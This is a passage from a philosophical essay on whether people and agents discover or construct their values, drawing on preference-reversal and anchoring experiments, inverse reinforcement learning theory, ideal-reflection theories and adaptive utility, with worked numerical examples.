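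Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. If a pupil hands in perfect homework, her teacher thinks she understands the subject. If he then learns that her mother is a mathematician who helps her every evening, he is less sure that she understands it, even though the homework is as good as before.

Plain reinforcement doesn't predict this last stage. If rewards simply strengthen or weaken a tendency, a bad experience makes the man less likely to eat escamoles, by an amount that depends on how bad it was. The source of the disgust makes no difference, and only better experiences can reverse the effect. On Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, he can reverse some of it by thinking, without any new reward. Two people who felt the same disgust should also end up with different estimates if only one of them knows about the automatic aversion. The nutrition stage distinguishes the two accounts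 less clearly, since a reinforcement learner that could predict the effects of its actions might also respond to news about health.

Both processes seem to occur in ordinary life. Someone who comes down with flu after eating oysters may be unable to face them for years, even though she knows that a virus made her ill. Her appetite has changed as we would expect from reinforcement, but she still thinks oysters would be worth ordering if the queasiness passed, and that opinion is more like a belief.

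The proposal has a weak point, though. The man can explain his disgust away only if he already thinks that his aversion to insects is not one of his values. Another diner with the same sensations might decide that he does care about not eating larvae, and discount the pleasant taste instead. Their feelings can't settle who is right, because they disagree about which feelings count as evidence. Wentworth and Lorell can answer that every inference from evidence begins with some prior opinion. That is true, but it means that Ann can't learn what she values from felt reward unless she already has some idea of it.

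### Two ways of asking about a bet

The main objection to the discovery view is that people form their preferences on the spot and then describe them as discoveries. Ann considers a question she has never faced, puts together an answer from whatever comes to mind, and says she has found out what she wants. If no preference existed before the question, her earlier opinion about it can't have been false, and step 1 of the argument from error fails.

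We can test this by asking Ann about her preference in different ways. If the preference is already there, her answers should roughly agree, as two thermometers in one room should. If she constructs it, her answers may depend on how we ask.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired safe bets with long shots that had about the same average payout. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet on its own.

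| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Real play | No | No | Yes |
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

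In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed their preference every time they chose the safe bet, later putting a higher price on the long shot. They rated their preferences as strongly when they went on to reverse them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent when they chose.

In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to prevent careless answers. Each student worked alone with an experimenter, saw every pair three times, and heard his earlier answers before giving a final one. To sell a bet, he named a price and the experimenter drew a counteroffer at random. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he received it; otherwise he played the bet. His price affected whether he sold but not how much he got, so he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him. Six of the fourteen students still reversed at every opportunity, and five more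 did so sometimes.

Random slips can't explain these results. Suppose each student has one true preference but sometimes misreports it by accident. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the safe bet is the true favourite. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated the values of *p*(1 − *p*) needed to produce their data, and got 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. No value of *p* fits, because *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25. Even at that maximum, where *p* is a half, slips would produce both kinds of reversal equally often.

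Their explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. This suggests that prices are a faulty measure of utility and choices may be a sound one, which would suit a defender of the discovery view. But the second experiment makes that hard to maintain. People's choices correlated strongly with the difference in possible losses (0.82) and almost not at all with the relative size of the winnings (−0.03). The size of the winnings did affect their prices, and the difference in losses had no comparable effect on them. Anyone who cares about money presumably cares about both winnings and losses, so neither method captured everything that mattered to these people.

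Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed eleven students from the third experiment and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter showed them how he could use their answers as a money pump. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed an answer may have recognised a mistake, but they may also have made up a new preference to satisfy the experimenter.

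In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that patrons of a Las Vegas casino made the same reversals as students. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted despite the economists' changes in method. Grether and Plott found more reversals when real money was at stake, although economists have since questioned the measure behind that comparison.

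### Prices from a social security number

Despite preference reversals, each method might still measure something stable when used alone. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) challenged that too. In the study, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of the answers led to real sales.

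Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The numbers were irrelevant to the products' value, but they correlated with the offers for all six products, with coefficients between 0.32 and 0.52. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

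A shopper might not know what a keyboard is worth to her because she has never used that model. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues let 132 people hear an unpleasant 30-second noise before asking what payment they would want to hear it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. As a result, the 50-cent group listened to fewer noises and earned less money. Both groups asked for more, in similar proportions, when the noise was longer.

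Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact price. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine, and happens to agree to $25. If someone then offers her a rare wine for $25, she will accept, because she has already agreed to pay that much for a worse one. Her later answers fit the first, so they look as if they came from a settled set of values. A person who remembered all her choices and respected transitivity would never contradict herself, even if her first choice had been arbitrary.

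Memory and a wish to be consistent would give the tool theorist an explanation of coherent preferences that doesn't rely on stable desires.

The size of the anchoring effect is disputed. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) ran four experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer. In the first, 79 students named selling prices for six goods. For five of the goods, the students with the highest numbers asked for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest. When 78 students named buying prices instead, the correlations with the random numbers were all close to zero. Another 108 students priced simple lotteries, and Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring. They conclude that anchoring on goods is real but small. Their study differed from the original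 in its goods, setting and source of numbers, so it doesn't show that the original result was a fluke.

Other attempts have also given mixed results. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The research blog Data Colada defended the original, arguing that the noise's length also had a smaller effect in the replication, so the anchor's relative effect was comparable. One of the blog's writers repeats the social security experiment with his class every year, and the blog counts these among the successful replications. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) describes earlier findings on preferences as inconsistent and the effects of anchors on factual estimates as robust.

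### Does practice uncover preferences?

Charles Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals, later proposed an explanation that favours the discovery view. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have stable and coherent preferences but have to learn which choices satisfy them. They learn through practice and feedback when they have a reason to care about the result. If he is right, the odd answers in experiments come from inexperience and should become less common as people practise.

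Some evidence fits the view that an agent can be wrong about its utility function. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) studied reversals in markets and with different incentives, and Collins and James credit this work with making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as we would expect if people had true preferences and occasionally made mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring on lotteries, and suggest this is because people are more familiar with risky choices about money.

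But if Ann's answers settle down with practice, she may have either discovered a preference or formed one. People who drink coffee every morning come to like it, and most wouldn't say they had always liked it. A better test is to give people different, irrelevant starting points and see whether their answers converge. If experience uncovers preferences that were already there, the starting point should gradually stop mattering.

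Ariely and colleagues ran this test twice. In the noise experiment, people set a price nine times and often heard the noise again in between, but the gap between the high and low groups did not close significantly. In the other experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against one another for payments to hear the noise. Some groups had first considered 10 cents and others a dollar. Bids tended to converge within each group, but the 10-cent and dollar groups did not converge on a common price. For a 60-second noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the dollar groups.

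This result also complicates the evidence from markets. Ariely and colleagues note that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids in response to the market price. A fall in reversals might therefore mean that bidders learned what a gamble was worth to them, or that they copied one another. Plott's defenders can reply, perhaps rightly, that nine rounds with an odd noise is too little experience. But they would need to say in advance how much is enough, or no result could count against the hypothesis.

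In 2001, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden argued that a fair test of the hypothesis should give each person only one distinct choice for real. They reviewed tests of expected utility theory that had used this design and found that people still violated the independence axiom, much as they do in Allais's lotteries. They concluded that the hypothesis gives no good reason to dismiss such violations. People might still have stable preferences, since someone could dislike risk in a settled way that breaks the axiom. But then no utility function would represent her preferences, and practice could not help her discover one.

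### An order without a price

The experiments count against a strong version of the existence claim, on which every person has a complete utility function that assigns a definite value to everything before anyone asks. In the noise experiment, people who were first asked about 50 cents set higher prices over the next nine trials than people who had considered no figure. That should not have happened if they already had a definite rate of exchange between noise and money. The weaker replications make this problem smaller for household goods, but they don't explain the reversals between choices and prices, which are much better established.

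A weaker claim about what exists is better supported: people seem to have a fairly definite order for many things, but only a rough range for what they would give up to get them. The business students knew that they preferred the keyboard to the trackball. In a further experiment, 90 people priced longer noises after using their social security numbers as an anchor, then ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off. The anchor affected their prices but had no detectable effect on the ranking. A utility function has to cover both the order and the trade-offs. Two people who agree about how much worse a long noise is than a short one still have different functions if only one of them would accept 40 cents to hear a given noise.

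Ann can therefore be wrong about some of her values and not others. If she says she prefers films to concerts, she may be mistaken, and the argument from error applies. If she says a free evening is worth $3,000 a year to her, there may be no exact figure she could get wrong, although $50 would be a mistake. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by Ariely and colleagues, raises the more radical possibility that people don't reliably know whether a familiar experience is pleasant at all. Even that wording fits the discovery view rather well, since people can only fail to know what they like if they like something.

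These experiments give little support to the idea that values are fixed. None of them followed people's values over years, and steady answers over a shorter period are weak evidence that the values existed beforehand. When Ariely and colleagues gave 44 people three different noises with three different anchors, the first anchor influenced the price people gave for the third noise more than the most recent anchor did. An arbitrary first answer can persist, and someone who saw only the later answers could easily mistake it for a long-standing value.

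## What would make a claim about one's own values true

If Ann says she values free evenings, and could be wrong about it, some fact must make her claim true or false. The main candidates are a structure in her mind, the pattern behind her behaviour, and what she would want after ideal reflection. Her answers about her values could be stable and still rest on an arbitrary starting point, so stability can't be what makes them true. Felt reward isn't a candidate either, because Wentworth and Lorell offer it only as evidence of values.

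### A structure in the mind

Perhaps Ann's brain stores her values, and her claims about them are true when they match what it stores. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from rewards how to act, gives this idea some detail. A reward is a signal that arrives at a particular moment, perhaps when Ann hears the first bars of a concert. The agent also keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes a given action in a given situation, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it corrects the estimate:

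new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best estimate at the next step − old estimate)

Suppose Ann's estimate for setting out to a concert is 0.5. The tram ride brings no reward, but once she reaches the hall her best estimate is 1. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount of 0.9, her new estimate for setting out is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5) = 0.58. On this picture, her brain contains rewards for what she enjoys in itself and expectations for what leads to it.

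Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that rewards and expectations together leave out some of what a person values. Before an agent can attach a number to anything, it has to divide the possibilities into options and outcomes, and Aronowitz thinks these divisions contain values too. Her main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha's conscious thoughts, feelings and speech are now secular, but she still divides her days at sunset and plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy, which the law forbids mixing.

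The question a person asks herself can change what she eats. Suppose she values a spicy lamb dish at 0.9, plain sausages at 0.3, and a spicy pizza and a plain macaroni cheese at 0.7 each, and that she picks a group by its average before picking a dish. If she asks "meat or dairy?", meat averages 0.6 and dairy 0.7, so she has the pizza or the macaroni. If she asks "spicy or plain?", spicy averages 0.8 and plain 0.5, so she has the lamb, even though she values each dish the same as before. Someone with unlimited time would compare all four dishes and choose the lamb however they were grouped, and Aronowitz accepts that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents.

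One could object that the divisions merely reflect values that the brain stores elsewhere. This would be true of robots built to work in a hedge maze. The engineer decides what each robot is for and then gives it the map that produces the best plans for the least computing. A robot that trims the hedges needs to know how high they are, while one that only has to find the exit can use a floor plan. We could guess each robot's job from its map, but only because the engineer chose the map to suit the job. Aronowitz replies that people's divisions have other sources. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe motion. Masha's question about lunch comes from values that she no longer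 holds. Aronowitz adds that redrawing every division whenever one's values change would take a lot of effort and be risky, so we should expect some divisions to reflect old values.

This is good evidence that people's divisions don't simply follow from their current rewards, but weaker evidence that the divisions are values. French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction than German speakers do. Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for people's past values in their present divisions. She infers from general findings about memory that past values could be found there. A habit of sorting can also outlast any concern with what it sorts. A retired postman may still group his friends by postal district even though he no longer cares about postal districts.

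Aronowitz's account has more to offer when the way a person sorts options conflicts with their stated values. Hamza cares about birds, but when he buys windows he thinks only about whether they have one pane or two, even though he knows that a visible coating protects birds far better than a second pane does. If his values consist only of rewards, he should start sorting windows by their coating. On Aronowitz's account, a man who regularly overlooks what matters to birds is ambivalent about them, and he could become consistent either by changing how he sorts or by caring less. She also describes Zaid, who didn't care about birds but picked up his brother's way of noticing them. She thinks he now has some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure others will find this intuitive.

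If she is right, even a perfect scan of Masha's brain would show rewards, expectations and divisions from an earlier life rather than a single utility function. These components can favour different lunches. The claim that Masha values a secular life would be true of her rewards but only partly true of her as a whole. A scientist could combine the components into one function by weighting them, but nothing in the scan would determine the weights.

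### The pattern behind behaviour

An interpreter might ignore Ann's brain and ask which goal makes best sense of everything she does and would do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't be worked out from behaviour alone. They describe an agent as a goal, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour. The planner therefore includes all of the agent's skill, bias and clumsiness. A goal and a planner fit an agent if together they produce exactly what it does.

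Consider a robot that turns left at every junction.

| Description | Value of left | Value of right | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves left and plans well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Hates left and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Has a reflex and no goal | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the values are |

A robot that turns left at every junction may want to go left, may be planning perversely for some other goal, or may just have a reflex. Each description predicts a left turn at every junction, so testing the robot in more mazes can't separate them. Suppose we put a charger on the right when its battery is low, and it still turns left. It may want to go left more than it wants power, it may be planning perversely, or it may have a reflex that the charger doesn't affect. If we wall off the left exit and the robot climbs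 over the wall, it may want to go left, or it may have a more elaborate reflex that includes climbing. In general, any goal fits any behaviour, because we can pair the goal with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more data would not help. The uncertainty could also be a serious problem for anyone trying to help Ann, because whatever they do, some goal that fits her behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

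When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description. Suppose the shortest program for everything Ann would do is a million bits long. We can recover her behaviour from any goal and planner that fit her by adding an instruction to run the planner on the goal. That instruction might take 100 bits, so no pair that fits her can be shorter than 999,900 bits. But we can make a pair of almost that length by treating all her behaviour as a reflex and giving her no goal. We can make another with a goal that assigns 1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the highest value. A third assigns −1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the lowest value.

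A preference for simplicity may well give the right answer about the robot, which could easily be a bundle of reflexes. Applied to Ann, it implies either that she wants nothing or that she wants everything she does, including sleeping through her alarm. We would normally say that she wanted to get up and failed. To fit her behavior exactly, that description has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. A similar description of the students who priced goods after looking at their social security numbers would have to specify how far the numbers moved each offer, and why they moved offers for chocolates more than offers for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, as a conjecture, that this detail makes the intended description longer than the trivial ones. They do prove that reversing the signs of any goal and its planner hardly changes the description's length, so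 simplicity can't distinguish what Ann wants from the exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended description of Ann is a single digit, so Armstrong and Mindermann reasonably consider only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take short programs.

However, saying that the robot loves left and saying that it hates left may be two ways of describing the same thing. Under Elliott's test, two theories differ only in notation if a fixed conversion turns one into the other without ever changing the agent's preferences. Multiplying every value by −1 and reversing the planner is very similar to such a conversion. The two descriptions would differ in substance if hating left involved something more, such as distress at each turn. The reflex is different because its goal assigns 0 to everything, and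 no conversion can recover a 1 and a 0 from that.

### Assumptions that would settle the matter

If we assume that the robot plans well, it loves turning left. Revealed preference theory makes the same assumption about people, so it counts every lapse as something the person wanted. A weaker assumption is that agents make random mistakes, and make costly ones less often. In the standard version, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If left is worth 5 more than right, the robot turns left 99.3% of the time, and a run of a hundred left turns has a probability of about 51%. If left is worth 5 less, even one left turn has a probability below 1%. This makes it almost certain that the robot doesn't hate turning left, but only because the assumption rules out agents that tend to choose what they value less. The assumption also mistakes a consistent bias for a strong desire.

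Another approach is to look inside the agent, since different decision procedures can produce the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She decides to call his bet. She might want his money, or she might be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confidence and calls when the chance is below a half, she wants to flatter him.

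This method works only if we know what the parts of the procedure mean. The quantity we label "chance of winning" has to be Alice's estimate of her chance of winning. Similarly, if we open the robot and find a wire running straight from the junction sensor to the motor, we can call its behaviour a reflex. If we find two stored numbers and a circuit that compares them, the robot may have a goal, but whether the larger number represents liking or disliking depends on what else the robot does with it.

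Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We have to add these beliefs because observing behaviour can't supply them. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

An agent's introspective reports can tell an observer what it values only if the observer assumes they are sincere and accurate. Suppose a robot tells us that it loves turning left. To an observer, its words are more behaviour, and a reflex could produce them as well as the left turns.

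Introspection gives Ann more evidence about her values than an observer has, because some of her thoughts and feelings never show in her behaviour. An observer sees her get up late but doesn't see that she regrets it. But she could dismiss the regret as a remnant of a strict upbringing, much as the diner discounted his disgust at the ant larvae, so she still needs a view about which feelings count.

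Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's judgments about themselves are unstable. The order of questions can change the values people report. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to Allais's problem, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. Both findings show that introspection is fallible, which the discovery view already allows. They would be a serious problem for that view only if there were no fact that the changing judgments could get right or wrong.

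The theorem shows that if Ann's values consisted entirely of patterns in her behaviour, they would not include a definite goal. It doesn't show that she has no such goal, because someone who locates values in the mind can accept the result and treat it as a limit on what observers can learn.

### What the agent would want after ideal reflection

Peter Railton offers a standard that Ann's present mind and behaviour may both fail to meet. In *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986), he imagines a person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and perfect reasoning about means. Ann-plus is Ann with these improvements. Something is good for Ann if Ann-plus would want Ann to want it, or more generally to seek it, in Ann's actual circumstances.

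The definition refers to what Ann-plus would want *for Ann*. This wording is meant to avoid the conditional fallacy, which is the subject of *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). Ann-plus doesn't need a map because she knows every street, but she can still want Ann to carry one. Railton wants a person's good to consist of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) doubts that Railton's analysis can achieve all its aims. Railton's account is about what is good for Ann, but we can adapt it to say what makes her claims about her own values true.

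In his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposes a related theory, that our values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. By valuing something he means wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug does not value the drug. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. On this kind of theory, Ann can be wrong about her values even if her brain contains no record of them.

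Some of her mistakes can be explained without such a theory. If she rents a flat because she wants quiet, and doesn't know that an airport will open next door, her present values already count against the flat. Ideal reflection matters more when she knows the relevant facts and her desires still conflict. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses an example in which the philosopher Richard Brandt recommends such reflection to a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt says the professor should ask whether he would prefer the new post after "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for a thorough correction of desires by facts and logic.

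But suppose the professor already knows about the weather and the prestige of both universities, and can't decide how much each should matter. One course of therapy might have him vividly imagine ten more winters in Massachusetts, and another might have him imagine telling his colleagues that he is leaving. Both would use accurate facts, yet they could leave him with different preferences.

Critics of ideal-reflection theories think this problem is general. Full information has to include what it would be like to live each of the lives open to Ann, and one mind may be unable to hold all of it. To know what it is like to live contentedly in a village without ever wondering about other places, she would have to lack the knowledge of those places that full information requires. If she samples the lives in turn, the order may matter, since a year in a convent might make an orchestra seem noisy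 and a year in an orchestra might make a convent seem dead. Two versions of Ann-plus who sampled the lives in different orders could then know the same facts but want different things for her.

Someone has to choose between the procedures, and the critics argue that this choice is itself an act of valuing. We could choose without consulting Ann, perhaps by requiring calm reflection, but people notice some things when they are passionate that they miss when calm, and no fact about the world settles which state should count. We could let Ann choose by her present standards, but she may be undecided about those too, and if her choice can't be mistaken, her opinions about reflection have a power over her other desires that nobody has justified. Or we could let Ann-plus choose, but we would first have to decide which Ann-plus. Her approval of the procedure that produced her isn't enough to justify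 it, since Ann would also approve of her conversion if a cult had converted her.

### Settling for partial answers

Defenders can try to reduce the disagreement by limiting what the ideal self may recommend. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that my fully informed self can't want me to want something it would be irrational for me to want. I also need a rational way to acquire the desire, so my ideal self can recommend only what it could support with information it could reliably convey to me. If Ann-plus would love music that Ann has no reason to think worth hearing, Ann-plus can't reasonably want Ann to want it already. This excludes some strange advice, but two versions of Ann-plus might still give conflicting advice that Ann could understand and act on.

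The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked the different roles it can play in a theory of a person's good. It might correct a person's picture of her options, or it might determine which desires are really hers. An objection to one of these uses need not count against the other.

Lewis's definition also leaves open who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks what a dispositional theorist should say if people don't share the relevant disposition. A relativist can let each person's dispositions determine what is valuable for that person. This helps when Ann and her neighbours disagree, but not when different versions of Ann-plus do.

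A more modest reply is that a claim about Ann's values is true if every reasonable idealisation of her supports it, false if every one rejects it, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppose four versions of Ann-plus value a free weekly evening at $3,500, $4,200, $5,000 and $6,500 a year. Ann's own figure of $3,000 is too low, since all four put it higher, even though no exact figure is right. The job with less pay and more free evenings is better only if a free weekly evening is worth more than $4,000 a year. The four versions disagree about that, so whether she should take the job is indeterminate.

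This fits the pricing experiments better than a complete utility function does. It also means an agent can discover some facts about its values, though fewer than the name "discovery view" suggests.

A critic will ask which idealisations are reasonable. Almost everyone would exclude brainwashing, but some cases are hard, such as a novel that makes most of its readers more selfish without telling them anything false. Defenders can answer that many useful words have unclear boundaries. We know that some men are bald without knowing exactly how few hairs make a man bald. This answers the objection that the boundary is vague, but it responds less well to the objection that drawing it involves values. If Ann has to decide whether the novel would corrupt or enlighten her, she isn't simply finding out what she already values.

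### Fixity and authority

If values are structures in the mind, whether they are fixed is a question for psychology, and different parts may change at different speeds. Masha's opinions changed before her way of planning lunch did. If values are patterns in behaviour, whether they are fixed depends partly on how we separate the goal from the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine someone taking over a person's behaviour, by manipulative advertising in mild cases and by brain surgery in extreme ones. Two descriptions fit everything the person does. In one, the person always had a goal that prescribes one thing before the takeover and another after it. In the other, the person kept the old goal throughout but failed to pursue it after the takeover.

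If Ann's values are what Ann-plus, her ideally reflective self, would want for her, they can stay the same while her desires change, because a passing mood need not affect what Ann-plus would want. But we construct Ann-plus from the actual Ann. If ten years in an orchestra change Ann's temperament, the Ann-plus we construct from her at forty may want different things for her from the one we would have constructed at thirty. To call either set of values permanent, we would need a reason to privilege one starting point.

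A stored reward or an old habit of sorting doesn't have authority over Ann merely because it is in her head. Aronowitz thinks an agent has a reason to bring her divisions and her explicit values into line, but that reason doesn't settle which she should change. A pattern in behaviour has even less authority. If the simplest account of Ann is that she values whatever she does, none of her choices can ever count as a mistake under her utility function.

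Ideal reflection has a better claim to authority, because most people already defer to what they expect to think when they are better informed. In his part of the symposium, Michael Smith argues that someone who judges an option desirable must have some motivation to take it, unless she is irrational. He contrasts this with etiquette, where a person may know that a letter in the third person calls for a reply in the third person and not care at all. If Ann-plus is only a little wiser than Ann, Ann looks irrational if she ignores her advice. But if Ann-plus is so different that Ann can't understand her reasons, her wishes may seem more like a rule of etiquette, which Ann can recognise without accepting. On the tool view, Ann can still consult Ann-plus and decide for herself how far to follow the advice.

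## Learning what one values and changing what one values

An agent usually has to act before it has settled what it values. Suppose Ann, at eighteen, plans to study music, spends the summer at a music school, and then enrols in law in September. Her friends say her values have changed, but any of three things could have happened.

She may have learned something about the world, such as that orchestras are closing and few graduates find jobs. She still wants to play in an orchestra as much as before. Only the expected utility of studying music has fallen, just as the expected utility of setting out for the concert fell when the singer caught a cold.

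Or she may have learned something about herself. She played music all summer, found it boring, and now doubts that it was ever what she wanted most. This is value learning, in which her beliefs about which utility function is hers change but the function stays the same.

Finally, her utility function may have changed since June. Perhaps she really did love music then, but took on the ambitions of the law students she spent the summer with. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of change directly. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. An agent can learn, and change its behaviour a great deal, without modifying itself in this way. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard learning program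 follows a single policy throughout, because that policy already determines how it will respond to whatever it observes.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) mentions two ways to model an agent that updates its values. One is to give the agent a probability distribution over values that shifts as information comes in, which suits value learning. The other is to treat it as a series of separate agents, which suits cases where new values replace old ones.

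### Choosing before one knows

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced a theory of value learning in the 1970s under the name of adaptive utility. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops it and calls the unknown quantity the agent's state of mind. The agent's true preferences stay fixed, and only its beliefs about them move. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a similar approach for artificial agents. In the simplest case, the agent gives each candidate function a probability and values an act as follows:

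value of act = sum over candidates of (probability of the candidate × expected utility of the act under that candidate)

Suppose Ann has two candidate utility functions. Candidate A gives music 10 and law 4, and she thinks it is 70% likely to be hers. Candidate B gives music 2 and law 8, and she thinks it is 30% likely to be hers. Music is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 to her, and law is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. If she had to choose in June, she would choose music.

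She believes that a summer of music would bore her with probability 0.2 if A is hers and 0.8 if B is. The chance that A is hers and she gets bored is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance that B is hers and she gets bored is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the total chance of boredom is 0.38. If the summer bores her, the probability of A falls to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.37, and law becomes the better choice.

| | Chance | Probability of A | Value of music | Value of law |
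|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summer | | 0.70 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| After a boring summer | 0.38 | 0.37 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| After an enjoyable summer | 0.62 | 0.90 | 9.2 | 4.4 |

In June, Ann can work out what the trial is worth. If she enjoys the summer she will choose music, worth 9.2, and if it bores her she will choose law, worth 6.5. The average is 0.62 × 9.2 + 0.38 × 6.5, or about 8.2. Without the trial she would expect 7.6, so the summer is worth 0.6 to her. If she could find out for certain which utility function was hers, she would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so perfect knowledge would be worth 1.8.

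I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, since the agent can always ignore it. The result holds only under certain conditions. For example, asking for a trial could leave Ann worse off if the music school withdrew its offer from anyone who asked.

Trials also have drawbacks, and an agent may reasonably decide against one. If Ann had begun more than 80% confident in A, even a boring summer would have left music ahead, so the trial would have been worth nothing to her. She would have gone straight into music, with up to a 20% chance of having picked the wrong career. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, argues that such mistakes can last a lifetime. People are most likely to miss their tastes for things they rarely encounter or expect to dislike. Their choices may still become consistent, which is one more reason not to treat consistent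 choices as proof that someone has found out what she wants. A trial is easier to justify when the agent will face the same choice again, and Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration as an investment that yields information.

These results depend on the likelihoods 0.2 and 0.8, which represent Ann's view of what boredom is evidence of. Suppose she learns in August that her tutor bores nearly everyone, and raises the 0.2 to 0.7. The probability of A after a boring summer is then 0.67, and music still leads by 7.4 to 5.3. Wentworth and Lorell described the same explaining away in the case of the man who ate ant larvae. Ann's reasoning has the same weak point, because she needs some prior view of which feelings reflect her values.

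### Why learning has no foreseeable direction

Before the summer, Ann can also calculate how confident in A she will be after it, on average. This is 0.38 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.90 = 0.70, the same as her confidence now. The first product is the chance that A is hers and she gets bored (0.14), and the second is the chance that A is hers and she doesn't (0.56), so they must add up to the chance that A is hers. Her later valuations also average out to her current ones, 7.6 for music and 5.2 for law.

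Ann can still expect to change her mind, with a 62% chance that she will become more confident in A. But her confidence would rise by about 0.20 or fall by about 0.33, and these changes balance when weighted by their probabilities.

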